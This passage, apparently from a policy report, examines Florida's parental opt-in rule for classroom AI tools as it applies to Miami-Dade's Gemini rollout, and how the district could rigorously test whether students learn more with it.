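| Comparable alternative without AI | Unclear | An alternative for students whose parents do not opt them in |
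| Public list of approved tools | Unclear | A list that parents can find easily and staff update regularly |
| Records for at least 30 days | Gemini saves conversations for 18 months by default | Settings that rule out shorter storage, and a way for parents to see the records |
| Reports to the state | Administrators can see overall use of Gemini | Frequency and duration of use, with the grades and subjects |
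| Review of evidence | A plan to audit AI tools, with no public results | A review of whether each tool helps students learn |
| Limits on student data | Google's promise not to train AI on conversations without permission | A check that the terms also rule out selling data and building commercial profiles |
| No simulated friendship | Gemini refused romantic role-play in Common Sense Media's tests | A check on the customized versions that teachers build |
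| Staff training | Mostly voluntary courses | Required training on AI's risks and limits, and on the rule |

The duty to keep records should be among the easiest to meet, because even the shortest period Google offers for saved conversations is well over 30 days. The district mainly has to keep the history on and prevent students from deleting it. Answering parents' requests may be harder, because only administrators can search students' conversations. If parents of 1% of the 105,000 students asked to see a month of conversations, staff would have to handle 1,050 requests.

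Miami-Dade has published how many students can use Gemini but not how many do. Its reports to the state could fill that gap. The Florida Department of Education will require districts to report how often students use each tool and for how long, without data on individual students or teachers. It is unclear whether Google's reports for administrators measure time. Even if they do, the time spent would not show whether students were revising essays or having Gemini write them.

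Districts must review evidence on whether a tool improves student outcomes, such as independent studies or studies that meet the standards of the Every Student Succeeds Act, the main federal law on schools. Suppliers must disclose any such studies and the known limitations of their products. But a district may approve a tool that nobody has studied, because under the rule a lack of studies may not "by itself, preclude approval." Miami-Dade could therefore keep Gemini without showing that it improves student outcomes, as long as the district had reviewed whatever evidence there was.

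Another clause requires districts to ensure that the tools are "accurate, transparent, viewpoint neutral" and accessible to people with disabilities. No chatbot can fully meet this standard, because any chatbot may give a wrong date, and people disagree about what a neutral answer on immigration or abortion would be. In practice, the district will probably have to show that it tested the tool and corrects problems, though the rule does not specify an acceptable error rate or a particular test.

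The rules on companionship apply whether or not a parent agrees. Schools may not deploy AI designed, marketed or configured to simulate friendship or meet a student's emotional needs, or AI with humanlike features meant to keep students talking. Lowd's imitation of Kennedy is unlikely to count, because its purpose was to teach history. A teacher who customizes Gemini to be a cheerful "study buddy" for lonely ninth graders might break the rule, which covers how people configure a tool as well as how the company designed it.

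Training may be the district's most expensive duty under the rule. The rule requires districts to train teachers and administrators but sets no number of hours, and it is unclear whether every teacher must attend. Only about 1,200 of the district's 17,000 teachers are known to have taken AI training from the district or Pearson. If every teacher must attend, the AI Institute cannot continue as the main program in its current form, because its places are limited and its sessions are not recorded.

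### If 70% of parents agree

Nobody knows how many Miami-Dade parents will opt their children in. The following numbers are only an illustration, based on the 105,000 high school students the New York Times reported in 2025.

If the parents of 70% of students agree, 73,500 students can use Gemini and 31,500 need an alternative, an average of seven or eight students in a class of 25.

Many of those 31,500 may have parents with no objection. Suppose 80% of parents return the form, and seven out of eight of those say yes. The 70% then breaks down as follows:

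- 73,500 students have a parent who agreed
- 10,500 have a parent who refused
- 21,000 have a parent who never answered

Two-thirds of the students without access would lack it because their parents had not returned a form. Under the opt-out system in SB 482, those students would have access unless their parents opted out.

| | Opt-in | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| Students who can use Gemini | 73,500 | 94,500 |
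| Students who need an alternative | 31,500 | 10,500 |
| Average number in a class of 25 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

The 21,000 students in the middle account for the whole difference. If every family answered, both systems would give the same students access.

Even with opt-out, teachers would still need to plan an alternative. If parents decide independently and each has a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all 25 students in a class have permission is 0.9^25, or about 7%. At 95%, it is only 28%. Parents' choices will probably cluster by school and neighborhood, which would leave some classes with full permission and others with very little. But most teachers who want to use Gemini can expect to have at least one student who isn't allowed to.

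### Planning a lesson for both groups

The alternative has to be "substantively comparable in instructional quality and access." That is easy for some lessons. Lowd's students could examine a transcript of a real Kennedy speech instead of an imitation, and might learn more from it. Students preparing for the SAT could take the College Board's free practice tests, but they wouldn't get Gemini's personalized feedback.

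Chirino's lesson is harder to match without Gemini. The seven or eight students without it could comment on each other's paragraphs using the same grading standards, which would be about as fast, but the quality of the comments would depend on the classmate. Chirino could also comment on the paragraphs herself during the lesson, but eight paragraphs at five minutes each would take 40 minutes and leave her little time for the rest of the class.

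The late-night calculus help that Daniel Mateo hoped Gemini would provide is the hardest to replace. A textbook with worked solutions is available at any hour but cannot respond to a student's particular mistake. Maya Israel, a University of Florida professor who served on the task force behind the guidelines, expects this problem to be common. WFTV's *Parents will have to approve AI usage in Florida schools* (2026) reported her saying that AI provides a level of personalization schools did not have before, so there is "not a one-to-one relationship" between a chatbot and paper and pencil.

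Gemini personalizes instruction and a textbook does not, but students may not learn more from Gemini. Without evidence on how well Gemini teaches, a district cannot really judge whether a textbook is a comparable alternative. It could start by asking teachers to name the purpose of each lesson and check that the alternative serves it.

Teachers can also just stop using Gemini in class. Planning two versions of a lesson takes time, and a teacher who was already unsure about chatbots may decide it isn't worth the trouble. The district could end up collecting tens of thousands of signed forms for a tool that very few lessons use. Shared alternatives to Gemini for common activities, such as feedback on a draft or exam review, would make this less likely.

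### Families who are hard to reach

Parents may leave a form unanswered because they work two jobs, have moved, never open the district's emails or cannot read the notice. The rule requires plain, nontechnical language but does not mention translation. An English-only notice would not reach many Miami families, so the district should at least provide Spanish and Haitian Creole versions. Some immigrant parents may also hesitate to sign another official form because of federal immigration policy, which WLRN has linked to the district's falling enrollment.

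The families least likely to return the consent form could be the ones the district most wanted to help, such as those who cannot pay for SAT tutoring. If so, requiring opt-in will widen the gap in access to Gemini, though it is uncertain whether that would also widen the gap in learning.

The district can reduce the number of missing replies by including the form in annual registration, accepting answers by text message or having schools call parents who have not replied. It should also record refusals and missing replies separately, because a school where 30% of parents never answer may only have a bad mailing list rather than a disagreement with its families.

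### The arguments over opt-in

Education Commissioner Henry Mack defended the rule as a way to involve parents, telling WFTV that "they need to be at the table" so that they can make "an affirmative decision." Under an opt-out system, a district can treat an unread email as agreement. Israel said that the task force debated both approaches and that the guidelines were meant to protect privacy, hold suppliers more accountable and give parents rights.

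Parents have good reasons to want that choice. Common Sense Media rated the overall risk of Gemini's school version as high, and a parent whose child has been depressed might reasonably decline. Miami-Dade could introduce Gemini to more than 100,000 students without persuading their parents, but under opt-in it will now need parents' signatures, which gives it a reason to explain the rollout to them.

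Critics of opt-in can argue that a missing signature is poor evidence of what a parent wants. Permission also covers only the tools a school provides, so a teenager without it may use a personal account at home, without the school account's protections, while the parent believes the matter is settled. The rule makes more difference for young children, who have fewer ways to reach a chatbot on their own.

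The Florida Education Association, the state's main teachers' union, supports guidelines that protect children. Its president, Andrew Spar, told Waagmeester that parents should know about all potential uses of AI, but that teachers should not get extra work "without additional support." Double lesson plans are extra work, and the rule provides no money for them.

Orange County's AI policy does not mention an opt-out, but a spokesperson told WFTV that parents who object to a particular lesson may tell the teacher. That works only for parents who hear about the lesson in time. SB 482 would have been much better because it would have required schools to notify parents before any student got a login.

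On balance, requiring parents to opt in is defensible for a tool with known safety problems and little evidence of benefit, as long as the district works hard to get an answer from every family. If it sends one email in July and turns off the accounts of everyone who does not reply, parents will have had little say.

### Google Search and the consent rule

The rule could also affect Google Search. Google plans to offer schools Search only with its AI features from 2027. Those features write answers to students' questions, so a school that provides Search for research may be giving students an AI instructional tool. The district could argue that a search engine is a general reference source, but the rule's definition does not exempt such sources.

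If Search does count, students will need a parent's permission to use it at school. Administrators can already turn Gemini on or off for separate groups of students. If Google's switch for Search and its AI features works the same way, Miami-Dade could create a group for students without permission, who would lose Google Search but keep the rest of their school accounts. In the 70% example, that group would have 31,500 students.

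If a single setting controls Search and its AI features for the whole district, Miami-Dade would have to either turn them on and risk breaking the consent rule for students without parental permission, or turn them off and take Google Search away from every student. Students whose parents agreed should still be able to use Gemini, which has its own setting. Another search engine without AI answers would solve much of the problem in either case and would probably count as a comparable alternative.

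### Preparing for July 2027

It is unclear how far along Miami-Dade is with its own policy, which is the responsibility of the school board and its new superintendent, Rafael Villalobos. The board could combine this work with the guidance it ordered in August 2025, because the new rule also requires districts to address plagiarism, permitted uses and ways of verifying that students wrote their own work.

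The deadline falls in midsummer, when schools have the least contact with families. Students return in August, so a district that waits until then to send forms may have to switch off Gemini for most of its high school students on the first day. Miami-Dade could collect answers in the spring of 2027 from the parents of students in grades eight to 11, who will make up nearly all of its high school enrollment that fall. A trial at a few schools before then would show what share of parents reply to the first message and how many more reply after a phone call.

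## How to tell whether students learn more

More than a year after Gemini reached all of Miami-Dade's high schools, the district has not published how many students use it or whether they learn more with it. The closest thing to an official check is a screen-time review that staff presented to a school board committee in July 2026, which mostly covered other software.

### The screen-time review

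Board member Roberto Alonso proposed the review in May 2026 with five co-sponsors. His item, *Analysis of Student Screen Time and Review of Digital Instructional Tool Use* (Miami-Dade County Public Schools, 2026), called for estimates of screen time in every grade, at school and at home, and for figures on how much students used each digital tool. Alonso also wanted to know whether the district's process for approving and renewing tools measured their instructional value, the most important question for Gemini.

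The district aims to limit students from kindergarten through eighth grade to 90 minutes a week on digital learning tools in class, according to WLRN's *How much time do Miami-Dade County students spend on screens* (2026). Students who need extra help can get more time, such as another hour a week for math in grades six to eight. High school times vary too much between courses to give a single figure.

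The review concentrated on programs such as i-Ready, which helps students practice reading and math and tracks their progress. It left out computer work that a teacher or course assigns, such as researching and typing an essay, which would include most classroom use of Gemini. No figures for Gemini from the review appear to be public. The only use of Gemini that WLRN mentioned was by staff, who used it to build a website advising parents on screen time.

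Alonso told the committee that the report should reassure parents that the district "is not replacing our teachers with computers." The report offers some reassurance about i-Ready, but a target for certain programs doesn't measure how long students spend on screens. A student could meet the target and still spend most of the day on a laptop.

Westport Public Schools (2026), a much smaller district, made a fuller count that included any use of a device by a student, even required work at home. It surveyed students, parents and staff and also examined device and network activity. ASCD's *From Panic to Proof* describes how staff looked back at two weeks of school-day data for 80 randomly chosen students per grade, so that teachers could not change their habits in advance. A random sample of 80 would show what share of a grade had opened Gemini in a two-week period to within about 11 percentage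 points. This holds even in a huge district, because precision depends far more on sample size than on enrollment.

Daniel Mateo, who led the Gemini rollout, said staff compare students' use of a program with their performance, but that the analysis is "strictly correlative." He was right to add that caveat, because weak students get extra time on these programs, which can make a good program appear to lower scores. Diligent students may also practice more and score higher anyway, which would make a useless program look effective.

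Alonso said the district should use only products that improve outcomes and have an educational purpose "supported by research." If he means that literally, Gemini does not yet qualify, because a correlation is not proof that it improves outcomes. Vice Chair Monica Colucci saw "wonderful possibilities" in AI but said children must first "develop cognitively so that they can think for themselves." She wanted students to judge a chatbot's accuracy from what they had already studied, so a good evaluation would test what they know without the chatbot's help.

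### Access, use and test scores

In its reports, Miami-Dade County Public Schools mostly measures access and training. Its March 2025 technology report lists an "AI Learning Assistant" for grades 9 to 12 but gives no figures on student use.

Test scores are easier to find. The spring 2026 state results from Miami-Dade County Public Schools (2026) cover reading and writing through 10th grade, as well as algebra, geometry, biology and US history. Comparing them with results from before Gemini would not isolate its effect, because scores were already rising. Between the 2022–23 and 2024–25 school years, the share of students at or above grade level went from 57% to 66% in Algebra I, from 65% to 74% in biology and from 66% to 75% in US history, according to Miami-Dade County Public Schools. High schools only began trying Gemini with students in the spring of 2025, so it can explain little or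 none of that increase. If biology rose another four points in 2026, there would be no way to tell how much was due to Gemini and how much to whatever was already raising scores by four or five points a year. The district also lost thousands of students in the meantime, which changes who takes the tests.

The district has proposed a better study for a different AI system. In December 2025 it asked the state for $3.5 million for a system that would analyze grades and attendance and suggest help for students who were falling behind. The Florida Senate's *Local Funding Initiative Request* (2025) promises a quasi-experimental evaluation, meaning a comparison of groups that were not randomly assigned. The system would serve a little over 800 high school students. There appears to be no comparable public plan for Gemini, which more than 100,000 students can use.

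Even the smaller plan has weaknesses. One of its two measures is how quickly a student gets help, which could improve without anybody learning more. Its budget also allots nothing for consultants and studies. It is unknown whether the Legislature provided the money.

### What controlled trials have found

A randomized trial avoids Mateo's problem by using a lottery to decide who gets the chatbot. With enough students, the groups should be alike in everything else, including diligence.

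The best-known example is an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with about 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Some practiced math without a chatbot, some with ordinary ChatGPT, and some with a version that gave hints instead of answers. Compared with the group without a chatbot, students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems correctly but scored 17% worse on a later test taken without it, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Those with the hint version solved 127% more practice problems but did about as well on the test as the group without a chatbot.

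Students with the ordinary version may have learned less because most of them, based on the chat logs, simply asked for the answer. That answer was right only 51% of the time, as PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reported. Current chatbots are much better at school math, but that might not help, because a student who copies a correct answer still misses the practice. The hints prevented the harm but didn't raise test scores, even though students did far better on the practice problems. A district that judged Gemini by the quality of the work students did with it could therefore greatly overestimate how much they learned.

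Good trials are rare. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 800 papers collected by October 2025 and found 20 with strong causal evidence. None was a high-quality study of students in US schools. Much of the research involved adults, other countries or a single short session. A prominent meta-analysis that reported massive gains was viewed 400,000 times before it was retracted, according to *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* (Riley, 2026).

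Three randomized trials reported in 2026 add to this, and their results differ widely.

In Sierra Leone, teachers led lessons with Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks. Math scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress, according to Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026). This is the most encouraging result for Miami-Dade because it involves Gemini. But Google was reporting on its own product. Teachers also directed the work, whereas Miami students can use Gemini without a teacher. Stronger students gained the most. If that also happened in Miami, Gemini could raise the average and widen the gap the district hopes to narrow.

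*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested Khan Academy, an online learning program, with an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor. Students seldom used the tutor. These schools are more like Miami's than Sierra Leone's are, but the students were younger than high schoolers and the product was not Gemini.

*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined AI tutoring across 30 instructors at a US university. Among sections of the same course, access to a tutor built into the course lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, a large loss. However, college students have more freedom over how they study than 10th graders do, and final grades differ from standardized test scores.

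Students in Tennessee largely ignored a chatbot meant to teach them, and students in Miami could do the same with Gemini's Guided Learning mode. Educational software has long had what Laurence Holt called the "5 percent problem," in which the published gains often apply only to the few students who use a program as intended. Riley argues that generative AI avoids this problem because students have embraced it. The Tennessee result complicates that argument, since the chatbots students have embraced are the ones that do the work for them.

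### The worry that students hand over their thinking

Some researchers call the habit of letting a chatbot do one's reasoning "cognitive surrender." The largest U.S. study of it, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), uses records from ALEKS, an online math program. It compares word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot in seconds, with graph problems, which they must solve by manipulating a plot on the screen. Over the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time high school students spent on word problems fell by 31% relative to graph problems. It fell by 27% for college students and 9% for middle school students, with no detectable change for fifth graders.

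On college placement tests, the drop in time disappeared when somebody supervised the exam, which suggests that students had not simply become more efficient. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem also fell by 25% on supervised tests, again relative to graph problems, while they rose on unsupervised ones.

That 25% is a fall in the odds of a correct answer, not in the percentage correct. If students start at 80% correct, their odds are four to one. Cutting those odds by a quarter gives three to one, or 75% correct, so the study's estimate implies a drop of about five percentage points. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* wrongly describes it as a fall from about 80% to about 60%. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds.

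The researchers could not see whether anybody used a chatbot, and the test results come from students entering college. Still, the contrast between supervised and unsupervised tests is hard to explain without chatbot use. High schoolers in Miami do the same kind of homework and face the same temptation to use a chatbot for it, whether or not the district provides one.

There is similar evidence from China, where Strömberg, Lei and Wu followed about 27,000 students in grades 7 to 12. Roughly 80% of them started using generative AI between 2023 and 2025. After five months, about half of the users had stopped doing their homework independently, Riley reports, and performance on the high school entrance exam fell by 24%. *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth* (Zhang, 2026) reports the researchers' suggestion that AI gives students a deceptive sense of fluency because tasks feel effortless.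 The students chose whether and how to use AI, so the study is weaker evidence of cause than a trial. It also provides little evidence about lessons in which a teacher sets the task and watches the class.

People often reply that guided use avoids the problem. Fesler and colleagues found tools that give step-by-step reasoning more promising than general chatbots, and the hint version in Turkey did no measurable harm. But the ALEKS records show students spending less time on a problem, whereas using AI as a tutor should make them spend longer, Rismanchian told Jill Barshay of The Hechinger Report.

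A chatbot can also help students learn when they cannot use it to finish early. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) tested timed assignments in which participants learned unfamiliar material, wrote about it and took tests. Those with AI learned more, although both groups spent the same time on average. The AI group spent a slightly smaller share of that time producing text and more of it reading and searching. Writing in class similarly limited how much time Maria Chirino's students could save on their paragraphs, but a student writing an essay over a weekend has no such limit.

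The argument for guided use is sound if students stay in the guided mode. Students in the Turkish trial could not switch from the hint version to an ordinary chatbot during practice, but Miami's students can, either in Gemini or on their phones.

Before most Miami students had Gemini, RAND judged that generative AI had a low likelihood of producing "measurable improvements in teaching and learning", according to a May 2025 New York Times article republished by WLRN. In a more recent RAND survey, students worried that AI was weakening their critical thinking, even as more of them said they used it for schoolwork, FutureEd reported. The survey cannot show whether their thinking has become worse, so it neither confirms nor refutes RAND's earlier judgment. It does suggest that warning students will not be enough to change how they use AI.

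### The claim about science scores

The Orlando television station WFTV reported in November 2026 that, in a study from the University of California, Irvine, students who relied on AI for research and writing scored 20% lower in science than other students (*Educators face pushback over classroom AI use as grades drop*).

No such study has been found. Rismanchian is at Irvine, but the ALEKS study is about math. The science result closely resembles one from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, students who did not use AI for tasks such as summarizing, drafting or research scored about 20 points higher in science than those who did. WFTV probably combined the two studies and reported the points as a percentage.

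A 20-point gap in science scores is much smaller than a 20% gap. The average science score in OECD countries was about 480, so 20 points is roughly 4% of it. *PISA 2025* (Schleicher, 2026) equates 20 points with about a year of learning. A 20% gap would be nearly 100 points, or almost five years.

Twenty points is still a large difference, but it does not show that AI lowered anyone's score, because students who struggle with science may be more likely to ask a chatbot for help. The OECD warned that the pattern may reflect "a complex mix of who adopts AI and how they use it," according to *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down* (Hong, 2026).

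The details support that caution. *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (The Star, 2026) reports that students who almost never drafted with AI averaged 509, against 481 for those who did so nearly every day. But weekly users of AI for general purposes scored about the same as non-users, and Hong wrote that on several common tasks, moderate users did better than both rare and daily users. If each use of a chatbot damaged learning a little, scores should fall steadily as use increases, and on those tasks they did not.

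Schleicher advises particular caution with US answers to PISA's questionnaires, which are the source of its information on students' use of AI. The average US science score rose by only two points between 2022 and 2025. Neither fact shows whether Gemini is helping or harming a particular child in Miami.

### Why Miami-Dade has no comparison group

Miami-Dade gave Gemini to every high school, so it has no similar group of its own students without Gemini to use as a comparison. The district could compare itself with another in Florida, but teenagers there use chatbots too, and the two districts would differ in many other ways. Comparing heavy users with light users inside Miami-Dade would have the same problem as PISA.

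The district's best opportunity to test whether students learn more with Gemini was in spring 2025, when high schools were already starting at different times. It could have chosen at random which schools went first. Delaying half the schools by one semester would have done students little harm and allowed a fair comparison between schools with and without Gemini.

From July 2027, Florida's consent rule will create a group of students without Gemini, but they won't be a fair comparison group. Parents who return the consent form may also be more likely to check homework. If their children already score 0.3 SD higher on average, a comparison the following spring would show a "benefit" of 0.3 SD even if Gemini had no effect. That is slightly larger than the gain in Sierra Leone. The bias could also go the other way if parents of struggling students were especially keen for them to use Gemini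 as a tutor.

Adjusting for earlier test scores would remove only part of this bias, because students with the same scores can still differ in motivation or support at home, which affect how much they learn during the year.

### How large a trial would have to be

A new trial could randomly assign half the schools to get intensive help in using Gemini for specific lessons, while the rest continued the program as usual. The main difficulty is that students in the same school resemble one another, so 500 students at one school provide much less information than 500 spread across the county.

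Suppose *J* schools are split evenly into two groups, and *n* students are tested in each school. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a share *ρ* of their variance lies between schools, one school's average has a variance of *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*. Each group's average covers *J*/2 schools, so the difference between the two averages has a variance of (4/*J*)(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

The smallest effect that the trial would be likely to detect is then about:

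2.8 × √[(4/*J*)(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)] SD

The 2.8 comes from the usual standards of a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. The table gives some results.

| Design | *ρ* = 0.05 | *ρ* = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 schools, 500 students tested in each | 0.16 SD | 0.28 SD |
| 60 schools, 100 students tested in each | 0.18 SD | 0.29 SD |
| 100 schools, 500 students tested in each | 0.13 SD | 0.22 SD |
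| 60 schools, 500 students, adjusted for earlier scores | 0.08 SD | 0.13 SD |

The last row assumes that earlier scores explain 80% of the variation between schools and half the variation within them. The district can use its scores to check both assumptions and to calculate *ρ* for each test.

Testing five times as many students in each school hardly makes the estimate of Gemini's effect more precise. Adding schools helps more, but Miami-Dade may not have 100 high schools. Adjusting for students' earlier test scores helps most, and it takes almost no extra work because the state already tests students every year.

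At *ρ* = 0.15 and without that adjustment, a trial in 60 schools would miss a gain as large as Sierra Leone's about one time in four, and a gain half that size about three times in four. The district might then announce that Gemini made no difference when the trial was too weak to detect one.

### Random training and random phone calls

Because students already have Gemini, a trial would mostly have to vary how much or how well they use it. In what is called an encouragement design, researchers encourage a randomly chosen group of students to use the tool more or better. They then compare everyone in that group, including students who ignored the encouragement, with everyone who was not encouraged. Comparing only the students who responded would bring back the bias that arises when students choose for themselves how to use Gemini.

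The drawback is that encouragement changes only some students' behavior, which dilutes the average effect. If it raised regular use from 20% of students to 50%, a benefit of 0.26 SD for the additional 30% would appear as an average difference of about 0.08 SD. Only the most favorable design in the table could detect a difference that small.

The AI Institute offers a better opportunity because it has had more applicants than places. The district could fill the places by lottery, then compare the students of teachers who won a place with the students of those who didn't. With 400 applicants who each teach 100 tested students, and 15% of the variation in scores lying between teachers, the formula puts the smallest detectable effect at about 0.11 SD. Honors and remedial classes would probably raise that share, so adjusting for students' earlier scores would matter here too. The result would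 apply to teachers who want the training, and it would show the effect of the whole course, including any lesson planning teachers do without students using Gemini.

Consent forms offer another way to measure the effect. In the earlier illustration, the parents of 21,000 students never answered. Staff could not phone all of them at once, so they could call in random order, reaching half in August and the rest in January. If every student later took a test, comparing the two halves could detect an average difference as small as about 0.04 standard deviations (SD), because the order would be random by family rather than by school. If the August calls raised the share of students with permission by 30 percentage points during the fall, that difference would correspond to an effect of about 0.13 SD for the students who gained access.

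This works only if the call affects scores through Gemini and nothing else. A caller who also mentioned a student's absences would spoil the comparison, because that could affect scores too. Some families would wait four months for a tool they might want, so the district should process any parent's request immediately.

Teachers could run much smaller trials within a lesson. A teacher might randomly assign students in one class to revise a paragraph with ordinary Gemini, with Guided Learning or with a classmate's comments. A week later, all the students would write a new paragraph by hand, and a teacher who did not know the groups would grade it. One class is too small for a reliable result, but 40 classes following the same plan could show which kind of help leads to better writing a week later.

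Whichever design the district chose, it should publish the plan and the main measure before seeing the results, and test students without letting them use a chatbot. It should also record how much each group used Gemini. Otherwise, if the study found no effect, the district couldn't tell whether the chatbot didn't help or, as in Tennessee, hardly anybody opened it.
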